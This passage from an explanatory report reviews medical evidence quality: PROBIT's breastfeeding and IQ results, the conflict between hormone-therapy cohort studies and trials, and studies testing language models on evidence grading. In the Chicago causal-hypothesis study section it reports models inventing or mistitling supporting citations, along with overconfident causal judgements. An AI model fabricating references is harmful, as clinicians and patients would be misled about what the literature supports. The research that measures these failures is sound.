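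The obvious confounder is the mother's intelligence, which is linked both to breastfeeding and to her child's scores. In a 2006 meta-analysis by Der, Batty and Deary, the difference between breastfed and other children disappeared after adjusting for the mother's intelligence, according to *Infant Nutrition and Later Health*. They also compared siblings in a long-running US survey and found no effect there either. *Regression to the mean in latent change score models* describes that comparison alongside an earlier one by Evenhouse and Reilly, in which breastfed children scored 1.68 percentile points higher on a vocabulary test than their siblings who were not breastfed. That is about 0.6 of an IQ point near the middle of the scale. When Der and colleagues pooled the two studies, the effect was weak and not statistically significant.

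Sibling comparisons can overstate or understate the benefit of breastfeeding. A baby who concentrates well may be easier to breastfeed and may also score higher later, which would exaggerate the benefit. Errors in recording how each child was fed would hide part of it.

### What PROBIT randomized

Because researchers can't assign mothers to breastfeed or not, the Promotion of Breastfeeding Intervention Trial (PROBIT) tested the effect of encouraging them to. It randomized 31 maternity hospitals in Belarus, together with their outpatient clinics, and enrolled 17,046 healthy babies in 1996 and 1997. Half the sites continued as usual. At the others, according to *Causal effects of breastfeeding promotion on child health*, staff received extensive training in how to promote and prolong breastfeeding and solve common problems. At three months, 43.3% of babies in the promotion group were exclusively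 breastfed, compared with 6.4% in the control group.

That is a large difference for a trial of encouragement, but more than half of the promotion group still did not do what the trial promoted, so the main intention-to-treat analysis dilutes any effect of breastfeeding itself. Yang and colleagues also estimated that effect with an instrumental variable analysis, which in its simplest form divides the difference in scores by the difference in breastfeeding. Among the children tested at 16, 45.2% of the promotion group and 6.9% of the control group had been exclusively breastfed for at least three months, a difference of 0.383 as a proportion. The promotion group scored 1.4 points higher on verbal ability, and dividing 1.4 by 0.383 gives about 3.7 points. Their full calculation gave 3.5 points (0.9 to 6.1).

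This correction assumes that promotion worked only through the kind of breastfeeding used in the calculation, but PROBIT raised both exclusive breastfeeding and total duration. When Yang and colleagues attributed the whole effect to any breastfeeding for at least six months, which differed much less between the groups, the estimate rose to 9.4 points. At most one of the two figures can be the effect of a single breastfeeding practice on its own, so an assistant that quotes either should explain how it was calculated.

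All the mothers in PROBIT also intended to breastfeed, so the trial compared more breastfeeding with less. It cannot establish what happens to a child fed formula from birth.

### PROBIT at ages 6 and 16

Kramer and colleagues reported the first intelligence results in *Breastfeeding and child cognitive development* (2008). At age six and a half, children in the promotion group scored 7.5 points higher on verbal IQ (0.8 to 14.3), 2.9 points higher on performance IQ (−3.3 to 9.1) and 5.9 points higher on full-scale IQ (−1.0 to 12.8). The paper called this strong evidence that prolonged and exclusive breastfeeding improves cognitive development.

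The clinics' paediatricians gave the tests, and they knew which group their clinic was in because they had delivered part of the programme. A paediatrician who believed in the programme might have prompted a hesitant child or scored a doubtful answer generously. This would inflate the difference between the groups, probably most on the verbal tests, where the examiner has to judge how good an answer is. Teachers also rated the promotion group higher in reading and writing, so examiner bias may not explain the whole difference.

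The wide intervals have a different cause. Researchers randomized whole clinics, and 31% of the variation in scores lay between clinics, so children at the same clinic added little independent information. With about 448 children per clinic, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 447 × 0.31, or about 140. The 13,889 children tested therefore gave about as much precision as 100 children randomized individually.

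At 16, the participants took a computerized test alone in a room, which removed the examiner's influence and cut the variation between clinics to 1–3%. The advantage mostly disappeared, with overall scores 0.8 points higher in the promotion group (−0.6 to 2.3). Of the seven abilities tested, only verbal ability (1.4 points, 0.3 to 2.5) and memory (1.2 points, 0.01 to 2.4) differed significantly, and only after adjustment for family background.

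The later test was less reliable. Its repeat scores correlated at 0.4 to 0.7, and random error shrinks differences on a standardized scale. But even if the correlation was 0.4, correcting for this error would raise the 1.4-point difference only to about 2.2. Either the early result was too high, or most of the benefit faded as the children grew up. Yang and colleagues consider fading plausible, since the cohort studies also show a smaller association in adolescents.

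They also analysed the same teenagers as an ordinary cohort, ignoring the randomization. After adjustment, exclusive breastfeeding for at least three months was associated with a difference of 0.2 points in overall score (−0.4 to 0.9). Children whose parents had not finished secondary school scored five to six points lower than those whose parents had degrees. In this population, the observational result was much the same as the trial result.

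| Claim | Certainty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting longer, exclusive breastfeeding changes overall ability at 16 by less than 3 points | Moderate | The adjusted interval ends at 2.3, but the unadjusted one reaches 3.1 |
| It slightly improves verbal ability at 16 | Moderate | Verbal scores were also higher at six, but the lower limit is close to zero |
| Breastfeeding, compared with formula from birth, raises intelligence | Very low | No trial in healthy full-term babies, and the cohort association shrinks or disappears with better control of confounding |

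A rater who worries about testing seven abilities at once could reasonably lower the second grade to low. The third grade matters most to a mother who cannot breastfeed and asks whether formula will harm her child's intelligence. Although a trial exists, the sibling studies give her the best available answer, and they suggest that any difference is small.

Careless citation can hide these distinctions. *Association between breastfeeding and intelligence, educational attainment, and income at 30 years*, a report on a Brazilian cohort, describes PROBIT's early result as IQs that were 7.5 points higher, but that difference was in verbal IQ. The difference in full-scale IQ was 5.9 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

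### Hormone therapy in nurses and in a trial

Menopausal hormone therapy supplies estrogen, usually with a progestin, a second hormone that protects the lining of the uterus. In the 1990s doctors often prescribed it to prevent heart disease, relying largely on cohort studies, most prominently the Nurses' Health Study. *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000) followed 70,533 postmenopausal nurses for up to 20 years. Current users' risk of major coronary events was 0.61 times that of women who had never used hormones (0.52 to 0.71). For users of estrogen plus progestin, it was 0.64 times (0.49 to 0.85).

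Users were leaner and smoked less, but adjusting for these and other risk factors raised the estimate only from 0.54 to 0.61. Adding diet, exercise and aspirin raised it to 0.64. The E-value for 0.61 is about 2.7, so a single unmeasured confounder would need to be fairly strong to explain the result.

The Women's Health Initiative (WHI) then randomized 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to estrogen plus progestin or a placebo. Its monitoring board stopped the trial early, after an average of 5.2 years, because the overall risks exceeded the benefits. Manson, Hsia and colleagues (2003), in *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease*, reported a hazard ratio for coronary heart disease of 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54), with 39 cases per 10,000 women a year on hormones and 33 on placebo. In the first year the ratio was 1.81. About four in ten women in each group stopped taking their tablets,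 but that doesn't explain the lack of protection, because the ratio rose to 1.50 when the researchers stopped counting women soon after they quit. A parallel trial of estrogen alone, in women who had had a hysterectomy, found no overall heart benefit either.

The cohort and the trials agreed about stroke. Grodstein and colleagues found a 45% higher risk among women taking estrogen plus progestin, and the WHI trials also found more strokes among women taking hormones.

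### Why the nurses and the trial disagreed

A comparison of current users with never-users can make a harmful drug look protective. Suppose 10,000 women start hormones and 10,000 similar women do not, and 200 in each group are vulnerable because their arteries are dangerously narrowed. In the first two years, 100 of the vulnerable users and 40 of the vulnerable non-users have a heart attack. After that the hormones have no effect, and half of the remaining vulnerable women in each group have a heart attack, 50 users and 80 non-users. Counting from the start gives 150 cases against 120, a relative risk of 1.25. Counting only the later years gives 50 cases among 9,900 users and 80 among 9,960 non-users, a relative risk of 0.63. The long-term users have a lower rate, even though the hormones prevented no heart attacks, because early heart attacks had already removed more of the vulnerable women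 from their group.

The nurses' study was vulnerable to this problem because women reported their hormone use only every two years. A woman who began treatment between questionnaires and had a heart attack before the next one counted as a non-user. Only 18 of the 259 coronary events among current users occurred in women recorded as having used hormones for less than two years, and the relative risk for those women was about 0.40.

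*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalyzed the nurses' data as a series of trials. Each one compared eligible women who started estrogen plus progestin with eligible women who did not, and counted heart disease from then on, whether or not the women later stopped or started treatment. The table compares the results with the WHI's. The WHI's overall figure is the published hazard ratio, and the others are simple risk ratios calculated from case counts in I.M. Matters' *Combination hormones for menopause don't reduce CHD risk* (2010).

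| | Nurses, analysed like a trial | WHI trial |
|---|---|---|
| Whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) | 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54) |
| First two years | 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) | 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12) |
| Women within 10 years of menopause | 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) | 0.89 (0.55 to 1.44) |
| All other women | 1.12 (0.84 to 1.48) | 1.31 (1.03 to 1.66) |

Most of the protection disappeared without any new data. The fact that some women stopped treatment does not fully explain this, since adjusting for it gave an estimate of 0.98. Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the remaining gap. Women in the WHI were 63 on average when they started, and a shorter follow-up gives more weight to the dangerous first years of treatment. The confidence intervals are wide enough that some confounding may remain, but the original conflict came mostly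 from comparing different women at different stages of treatment.

### Women who start near menopause

These results encouraged the timing hypothesis, which holds that estrogen protects healthy arteries but is useless or harmful once plaques have formed. The evidence for this hypothesis is thin. Among WHI women within ten years of menopause, 31 of 2,782 in the hormone group developed coronary heart disease, compared with 34 of 2,712 on placebo. The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in risk to a 44% increase, and chance could also explain why the results for these women differed from those for women further past menopause.

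A more recent WHI analysis of women with hot flashes, summarized by Shaughnessy, found a hazard ratio for cardiovascular disease of 0.85 (0.53 to 1.35) at ages 50 to 59 and 1.31 (0.90 to 1.90) at ages 60 to 69. The most encouraging figure comes from a 2015 Cochrane review, in which women who started hormone therapy within ten years of menopause had 48% less coronary heart disease. *Makary, RFK Jr. Exaggerate Chronic Disease Benefits of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* (2025), an article by FactCheck.org, points out that this result loses statistical significance without one Danish trial, which had about 1,000 participants, no placebo and no blinding.

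| Claim | Certainty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Estrogen plus progestin, started at around 63 on average, does not lower the risk of heart disease | High | The interval leaves almost no room for a benefit |
| Starting within 10 years of menopause lowers the risk | Low | The interval includes an important benefit and an important harm |
| Starting then halves the risk | Very low | The result depends on an after-the-fact subgroup and one unblinded trial |
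| Starting then adds no more than about 10 cases per 10,000 women a year | Moderate | The trial's upper limit is close to this figure, but it rests on 65 cases |

An assistant can therefore use the WHI to give a firm answer to a 68-year-old who wants hormones to protect her heart. For a 52-year-old with severe hot flashes, the trial's average result would overstate the danger to her heart. She needs the figures for women near menopause, along with the other risks, including the 24% increase in breast cancer that the trial found with estrogen plus progestin.

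### The FDA's decision on boxed warnings

On 10 November 2025, HHS, the US health department, announced that the FDA would remove warnings about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxes on hormone therapy labels. Boxed warnings are the agency's most prominent, and these had been in place since 2003. The department reasonably argued that the warnings relied on data from women who were much older than most women starting treatment. But it also said that women who start early may cut their risk of cardiovascular disease "by as much as 50%", and an HHS fact sheet described a 50% reduction in heart attack risk.

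FactCheck.org traced the figure to a 1991 review of observational studies of estrogen alone, which had called for a randomized trial to confirm the result. The WHI was designed to provide that test. The officials also described the increase in breast cancer in the trial as statistically non-significant, which was true of the preliminary data published in 2002 but not of the full analysis a year later.

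Some researchers who disputed the claims of benefit did not defend the boxed warning. JoAnn Manson, a lead investigator of the WHI, told OPB (*The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*, 2025) that without the warning there might be more attention to how the findings differ by age and health. The WHI (2025) took no position on the warning, but noted that no similarly large trial had since changed the balance of risks and benefits, and repeated that women should not take oral hormones to prevent chronic disease. In February 2026, former members of the trial's safety board called for an independent advisory panel. The major menopause and endocrine societies don't recommend hormones for preventing heart disease.

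The FDA approved the first six new labels that month, according to *Outrage of the Month*, a critical article by Zeldes and Steinbrook (2026) for the consumer group Public Citizen. In its announcement, the FDA claims lower mortality and fewer fractures for women who start early, but no longer mentions a heart benefit. The agency did not ask companies to remove heart disease and breast cancer from the "Warnings and Precautions" section, according to an FDA text republished in MedBeats' *Hormone Replacement Therapies Can Help Women with Bothersome Menopausal Symptoms* (2026). An assistant that reads about the decision could easily mistake the removal of a warning for evidence of a benefit. The decision was about how prominently a label should display a risk, and it was not based on a new prevention trial.

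### How often observational studies and trials agree

Hormone therapy is the standard example of cohort studies misleading doctors, but cohort studies and trials rarely disagree that much. Cochrane's *How similar are estimates of treatment effectiveness derived from randomised controlled trials* (2024) pooled 34 reviews that compared trials with observational studies on the same questions. The ratio of the trial estimate to the observational one averaged 1.08 (1.01 to 1.15). If observational studies found a relative risk of 0.80, trials would find about 0.86 on average. The reviewers rated this evidence as low certainty, partly because many of the 34 reviews had weaknesses.

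An average ratio near 1 can also result from large errors in opposite directions. *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* matched 54 pairs of studies and found an average ratio of 1.00. But the prediction interval, the range expected to contain the ratio for a new pair, ran from 0.64 to 1.56, so a cohort estimate of 0.80 could correspond to a trial estimate anywhere from 0.51 to 1.25. *Evaluating agreement between evidence from randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* compared whole bodies of evidence instead of single studies and found a somewhat narrower interval, from 0.77 to 1.41.

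Observational studies agree better with trials when they are carefully designed. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 cases in which researchers had used observational data to imitate a specific trial, as Hernán and colleagues did. The average ratio was 0.97 (0.92 to 1.03). The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 cases that imitated the trial closely. In 79% of the pairs the difference was small enough to be due to chance, although this is more likely when studies are imprecise.

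These comparisons can only cover questions that have trials, and observational studies may do best on those questions. Wang and colleagues left out behavioural interventions, which would exclude breastfeeding promotion, and only one of their 106 pairs came from obstetrics. Their results are therefore weak grounds for trusting a cohort study of a painkiller in pregnancy.

The spread still helps in judging how far to trust a cohort result. A relative risk of 3 would remain a clear increase after an error as large as the nutrition range allows, whereas the 1.05 for acetaminophen and autism in the whole Swedish cohort could easily reverse. An error of that size would have moved the nurses' 0.61 to 0.95 at most, just short of no effect, but the trial found 1.24. Few errors are as large as the nurses' one, but an assistant working from cohort studies alone can't tell whether it is looking at one.

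## Can assistants rate evidence themselves?

An assistant can quote an expert panel's published grade of the evidence. But many questions have no grade, or only one that is older than the best studies, so the assistant has to rate the evidence itself. It can do this by reading the studies or by relying on what it learned in training. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on models that newer ones have replaced.

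### With the studies open

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a test of 284 questions based on the conclusions of 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how an outcome compares between two treatments. The models received the abstracts or full texts of the studies behind each conclusion, but not the review. They had to choose between five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data.

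Suppose three trials of 30 people each find that a herbal tea shortens colds by a day, and all the participants knew what they were drinking. A careful reviewer might call the effect uncertain, but a model that takes the results at face value would say that the tea shortens colds.

None of the 24 models came close to matching the reviewers consistently. The best, DeepSeek V3, agreed with them on 62.4% of questions (56.4 to 68.5), and GPT-4.1 agreed on 60.4%. The models were more accurate when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain. They were least accurate when the right answer was "uncertain effect", because they tended to pick a definite answer instead. Extra medical training did not help, and models that reason at length before answering were not consistently better.

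Polzak and colleagues concluded that the models lacked scepticism toward weak studies. They cite DeepSeek V3's accuracy, which was 92.5% when every study agreed with the review's conclusion and 41.2% when none did. The test itself produces part of this gap, because the researchers decided whether a study agreed by having DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that study alone. Any study the model misread therefore counted as disagreeing. The models' reluctance to answer "uncertain effect" better supports the conclusion, since it doesn't depend on how the studies were classified. Instructing the models to summarise each study's design and grade its evidence did not solve the problem.

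MedEvidence also left out reviews with more than 12 references, so it includes none as large as the Prada review of acetaminophen, which covered 46 studies.

### From memory

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) asked models directly to rate the quality of evidence. They drew questions from 8,533 Cochrane abstracts and had the models answer without seeing the abstracts. GPT-5 answered the clinical question correctly 67.8% of the time, but classified the quality of the evidence correctly only 38.8% of the time on a five-level scale, compared with 32.1% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o had produced the answer key from the abstracts. Wang and Chen checked 100 of its entries by hand and found 86 fully consistent with the source, so errors in the key probably explain only a small part of the low accuracy in rating evidence.

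GPT-5 answered 59.1% of the clinical questions correctly for the least-cited reviews and 79.1% for the most-cited. An assistant's memory is therefore least reliable on obscure topics, where the assistant is also least likely to know of a panel's grade.

GPT-5 also did very poorly at reporting whether a review had found a conflict between trials and observational studies, scoring 0.13 on a scale where 1 means finding every conflict with no false alarms. But the task required it to recall a detail from one abstract, so the result is weak evidence about whether it could spot a conflict between papers it was given to read.

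GPT-5 answered clinical questions far more accurately when given the abstract of the relevant existing review than when given abstracts on the same subject. Wang and Chen retested it on questions it had answered wrongly. It answered 79% correctly with the review's abstract, but only 23% with the three most similar abstracts from a search of PubMed, a database of medical papers.

The quality scores for American Heart Association guidelines were in roughly the right order but too close together. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged about 4.1 to 4.2 for recommendations backed by the best evidence and 3.6 to 3.8 for those based on limited data or expert opinion. A user who saw only one score could not tell which kind of evidence it reflected. The association also uses set phrases, such as "is reasonable" for a moderate recommendation, and a model can use these as cues without any information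 about the studies.

### Reading a grade from a model's activations

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes each word. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether these numbers contain information about the strength of evidence, even when the model fails to state that strength. The test used 20,611 short medical claims, each with one of four evidence grades, from high to very low.

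| Source of the claims | Number | Basis of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of trial reports | 19,870 | Ranking on an automatic risk-of-bias score |
| Medical practices that a trial later overturned | 395 | The apparent strength of the evidence before the reversal |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force | 224 | The panel's own findings |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 122 | The panel's letter grades |

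Tayebi Arasteh ran every claim through 22 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and inspect, with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. The method had three steps:

1. Record the activations at the last word of the claim, at each layer of the model.
2. Use 14,425 of the claims to fit a formula that gives each activation a weight and turns the weighted sums into a probability for each grade. This formula is called a linear probe, and fitting it leaves the model unchanged.
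3. Choose the best layer on a second set of claims, then test the probe on 3,093 claims that played no part in fitting it.

The probe's score for each grade is its AUROC, the percentage chance that it ranks a random claim with that grade above a random claim without it. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. The median model averaged 71.8 across the four grades, and the smallest model did best, at 75.7.

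Tayebi Arasteh also asked the models to state the grade in words. When given no examples, six of the 22 gave no usable set of answers because they either repeated one grade almost every time or ignored the required format. The median accuracy of the other 16 was 22.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing and about 47% for the probes.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims were graded "low", so answering "low" every time would have scored 48.5%, better than the typical probe. Correlation with the assigned grades is more informative because answering the same way every time gets no credit. The correlation was 0.34 for the probes. For the stated grades it was −0.03, or 0.08 when the prompt included eight worked examples, so they carried almost no information about the assigned grades.

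### What the probe had picked up

The activations might reflect how well studies support a claim, or only the claim's wording. Tayebi Arasteh checked this by training a classifier that counts words and word fragments and has no access to the models. It reached an AUROC of 78.9, higher than any of the probes. Adding the activations to the word counts made the predictions worse for all 22 models. Given two claims with different grades, the word-counting classifier also ordered them correctly 8 to 9 percentage points more often than the probes did.

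A probe that had learned what makes evidence strong should also work on grades from a panel that wasn't in its training data. When Tayebi Arasteh fitted the probes on two grading systems and tested them on a third, AUROC fell to 52, close to chance. On unfamiliar medical topics it averaged 58, but ranged from 39 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. The very high scores came from topics whose claims nearly all had the same source, so detecting that source's vocabulary was enough. For example, the Community Preventive Services Task Force's findings were all graded low or better, so a probe could use phrases typical of that panel to rule out "very low", whatever the studies had found.

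The probes beat a classifier that used only the claim's length, its density of hedges and how common its words were, so cautious wording alone did not explain the signal.

Tayebi Arasteh suggests using a probe or a text classifier to flag weakly supported claims for a clinician to check. The probes reached an AUROC of 69 and an accuracy of about 71%. But 73% of the test claims had weak support, so flagging every claim would have been slightly more accurate. A flag that depends on vocabulary would also easily go wrong, since a confident press release and a cautious abstract can describe the same trial.

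The grades limit what the study can establish about rating. More than 96% come from Trialstreamer, where the top band of an automatic score became "moderate", the middle band "low" and the bottom band "very low". These bands rank trials against each other and don't correspond to GRADE's levels, which depend on a whole body of evidence. The models also saw only the claim. Even a human expert could not reliably grade a sentence such as "the drug reduced pain at six weeks", because it omits whether patients knew what they were taking.

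The study tested no frontier models, and Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that better prompts or some extra training might narrow the gap between stated and recoverable grades. The study is good evidence against asking a small open model for a one-word grade of an isolated sentence, but weak evidence about what a frontier assistant can do with the full papers.

### How newer models weigh results

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, on laboratory and genetic data. A typical hypothesis was that a given drug lowers a given gene's activity in one line of cancer cells. The models received up to 16 results from related experiments and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The researchers knew the answer from an experiment they had withheld from the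 models.

Both models could tell stronger hypotheses from weaker ones, with AUROCs of 0.75 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.74 for GPT-5.6-Sol on a scale from 0 to 1. But neither model's probabilities scored significantly better on a standard forecasting measure than answering 50% every time, mainly because they were too low on average. Half of the hypotheses were true. Telling the models to start from 50% helped somewhat but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

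The models also overreacted to single results. Igoe and colleagues compared how far each new result moved a model's odds with how far it should have moved them, judging by how often such hypotheses turned out to be true. Qwen3, an open model, did worst when it answered without reasoning first. Its shifts were about eight times too large on a logarithmic scale, so if one result moved it from 50% to 90%, a move to about 57% would have been justified. The frontier models also overreacted, but less. An assistant that did the same when answering a health question would give too much weight to whichever study it had just read.

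Some of the errors resemble misjudgments of what GRADE calls indirectness. Biologists had ranked the kinds of evidence by relevance. In the drug experiments, the models gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work the same way, and Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries of gene activity than to specific measurements.

Training can correct part of this. Igoe and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3 by rewarding accurate probabilities, and it learned to adjust its probabilities by close to the right amount when it saw new results. When they trained another version without one of the three fields, its probabilities in that field stayed reasonable, but it lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses there. A model trained this way on cell biology would therefore probably need further training before it could judge sibling comparisons or drug trials. The models also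 saw the experiments as short, structured summaries, so they did not have to find flaws in how the research was done.

### Checklists and calculations

Rating evidence involves many smaller tasks, and models do much better at some than others. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, human reviewers and the papers' authors checked rheumatology papers against STROBE, a list of what a report of an observational study should contain. Overall agreement was 85%, mainly because of items that only require finding a standard part of a paper. On more demanding items, the models and senior experts tended to be stricter than junior reviewers, who more often accepted what the authors had written. But STROBE covers what a paper reports, so a paper can meet its requirements even if the study has serious flaws.

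Judging bias is harder. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* compared models' ratings of trials with Cochrane's. The overall judgements matched in 57.5% of cases for the effect of being assigned a treatment and in 70% for the effect of following it. Human disagreement accounts for some of the mismatch. On whether researchers had reported results selectively, the models matched a second group of human reviewers 93.8% of the time but Cochrane only 73.8%, so the two groups of humans must have disagreed in at least a fifth of cases. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found that, when judging how trials had randomized people, the model agreed with humans about as well as humans agree with each other. Its agreement on overall bias fell clearly short of the 80% that the most consistent human reviewers reach.

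Calculation is the easiest part to delegate to an assistant. Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, gave four models the details of four published observational studies and asked for 11 E-values, which measure how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. The prompt did not include the formula. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro got all 11 right, while DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23. The formula printed in the paper mistakenly omits the step of inverting ratios below 1, so it would give 1.18 for a ratio of 0.94, but the three successful models gave the correct value, 1.32.

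The same three models also interpreted the E-values sensibly. They called confounding an unlikely explanation for a result with an E-value of 4.25, and a possible or highly likely one for results with E-values below 1.4. A study of smoking and lung scarring had called confounding not a very plausible explanation for results with E-values from 1.8 to 3.7. ChatGPT and Claude were more careful here than the original researchers, calling it unlikely only for the result with the highest E-value.

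The models' suggestions for missing confounders were plausible but varied in quality. One of the studies compared survival among people taking different drugs for Alzheimer's disease. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini named disease severity, which influences both the choice of drug and how long people live. ChatGPT suggested diet, sleep and stress but missed severity, which an epidemiologist would ask about first. Xiang and colleagues tested the models on only four studies. They provided only the main estimates, so the exercise did not cover E-values for the confidence limits.

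### Rejecting false causal claims

In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Islam and colleagues at the University of Illinois Chicago tested whether eight models could reject causal claims that lack support. They gave the models 17 hypotheses about people with diabetes, one of which was that poor circulation in the leg veins causes foot ulcers. Four clinicians had judged 11 of the hypotheses supported and six unsupported.

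Most of the models accepted all 11 supported hypotheses, but none rejected more than three of the six unsupported ones, and some rejected only one. Overall, they were right on 9 to 14 of the 17, compared with 11 for answering "yes" every time. The prompt contributed to the wrong acceptances by telling the model that "you are trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis". But real users often ask leading questions too, especially when they already suspect a cause.

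The models' citations were worse than their conclusions. Ahmed and colleagues asked the models for up to three papers supporting each accepted hypothesis. None of the 46 papers Mistral cited existed, and even Gemini Pro, which did best, invented or mistitled 20 of its 48. The models were older, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, and several worked from memory, so the figures don't apply to an assistant that searches the literature.

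An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), found a similar tendency to accept causes. It tested three models on 1,000 invented sets of patient records in which people recovered equally often with and without a treatment. The models had to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini never answered 0, and its median rating was about 76. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 0 in about a fifth of cases. Avoiding the ends of the scale may have inflated the ratings, but it can't explain a median of 76. All three models are now obsolete, and current ones may behave differently. A new version of this test would be easy to run because the correct answer is always known.

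### Products that print a grade

OpenEvidence (2026), whose medical search engine many US clinicians use, announced a feature in July called EvidenceGrade, which gives a letter grade to the evidence behind an answer. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*, the system first checks whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance, and weighs the strength of the study designs, their consistency and precision, and how directly they apply.

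| Letter | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable designs: trials, rigorous reviews, well-conducted prospective cohorts, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as small samples or observational evidence about a treatment |
| C | Weaker designs, such as expert opinion, or stronger ones with several serious limitations |
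| D | Case reports, laboratory work or reasoning from mechanisms |
| U | No grade possible |

OpenEvidence says the feature builds on GRADE, but the letters don't correspond to GRADE's four levels. Since "best achievable" depends on the question, a well-run prospective cohort could get an A where trials are impossible, as they are for acetaminophen and autism. Under GRADE, the same cohort would normally start at low certainty. A guideline can also make a strong recommendation based on weak evidence, and counting the guideline as evidence risks counting its studies twice. Clinicians could confuse the letters with those the US Preventive Services Task Force uses to grade recommendations.

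Published checks of OpenEvidence have not yet covered its letter grades. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 4,979 citations that the search engine returned for 150 prompts and could not confirm that any were fabricated. That is a great improvement on the models in the Chicago study, but they did not test whether the papers supported the answers. Fierce Healthcare reports no figures on how often the grades agree with expert ratings. The company describes the feature as a starting point and a complement to traditional reviews. Until it publishes a comparison with panels' grades for the same questions, clinicians can treat a letter as a rough guide to the types of study behind an answer, but not as a certainty rating.

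### What to delegate

None of these tests compared an expert panel's grades with those of a current frontier model given the full papers and GRADE's rules. Such a test should not require perfect agreement, since trained human raters also disagree. In the meantime, it makes sense to divide the work by how easily someone else can check it.

| Task | What an assistant can do | What still needs expert judgement |
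|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Find how each study assigned treatment, measured exposure and handled missing data | Whether a flaw is serious enough to change the result |
| Confounding | Calculate E-values and list possible confounders | Whether a confounder that strong is likely |
| Inconsistency | Line up the estimates and their intervals | Whether a proposed explanation for a disagreement is credible |
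| Indirectness | Compare the patients, doses and outcomes with the question | Whether the differences matter |
| Imprecision | Check whether the interval crosses a stated threshold | Where to put the threshold |
| Final grade | Draft one, with a reason for each step | Whether to adopt it |

The rating for acetaminophen shows why the last column matters. An assistant could easily repeat the arithmetic behind the rating, but the grade of moderate depends on whether mothers' habits are as stable as that arithmetic requires. The assistant can't determine that through further calculation from the same data.

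When a user asks about a disputed claim, an assistant should first look for an expert rating of the same exposure and outcome, then for important studies or corrections published since. If these change how strong the evidence is, the assistant can explain how without inventing a new official-sounding grade.

If no expert rating exists, the assistant should say so and label any grade it gives as its own provisional estimate. It should start observational evidence at low certainty, as Core GRADE does, and raise the grade only for a reason it can state. This partly guards against the tendency to choose a definite answer when the evidence is uncertain. For a decision with serious consequences, such as stopping a prescribed drug in pregnancy, a provisional grade is a reason to consult a clinician first.

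## Putting a rating into words and numbers

Most people who ask an assistant about a medicine have never heard of GRADE, so the assistant has to express a rating in ordinary words such as "probably" and "may". Researchers have tested many of these words on readers, who often take them to mean something the writer didn't intend.

### The standard wordings

Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, published a template for turning a rating into a sentence. The verb phrase gives the size of the effect, and a qualifier such as "probably" gives the certainty of the evidence. For an invented headache drug, the template produces these sentences:

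| Certainty | Moderate effect | Small but important effect | Trivial effect or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The drug reduces headaches | The drug reduces headaches slightly | The drug results in little to no difference in headaches |
| Moderate | The drug probably reduces headaches | The drug probably reduces headaches slightly | The drug probably results in little to no difference in headaches |
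| Low | The drug may reduce headaches | The drug may reduce headaches slightly | The drug may result in little to no difference in headaches |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of the drug on headaches | The same | The same |

Writers describe a large effect as "a large reduction". They can use "likely" instead of "probably", and "the evidence suggests" instead of "may". At very low certainty, they can also state the direction of the effect, as in "the drug may reduce headaches, but the evidence is very uncertain".

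Cochrane Kidney and Transplant's *Reporting results in CKT reviews* (2017) similarly advises stating the certainty next to each result and using similar words for similar findings. Rutter, Chou and colleagues (2020), writing for a US health research agency, suggest instead building sentences from five elements, including the direction, size and clinical importance of the effect.

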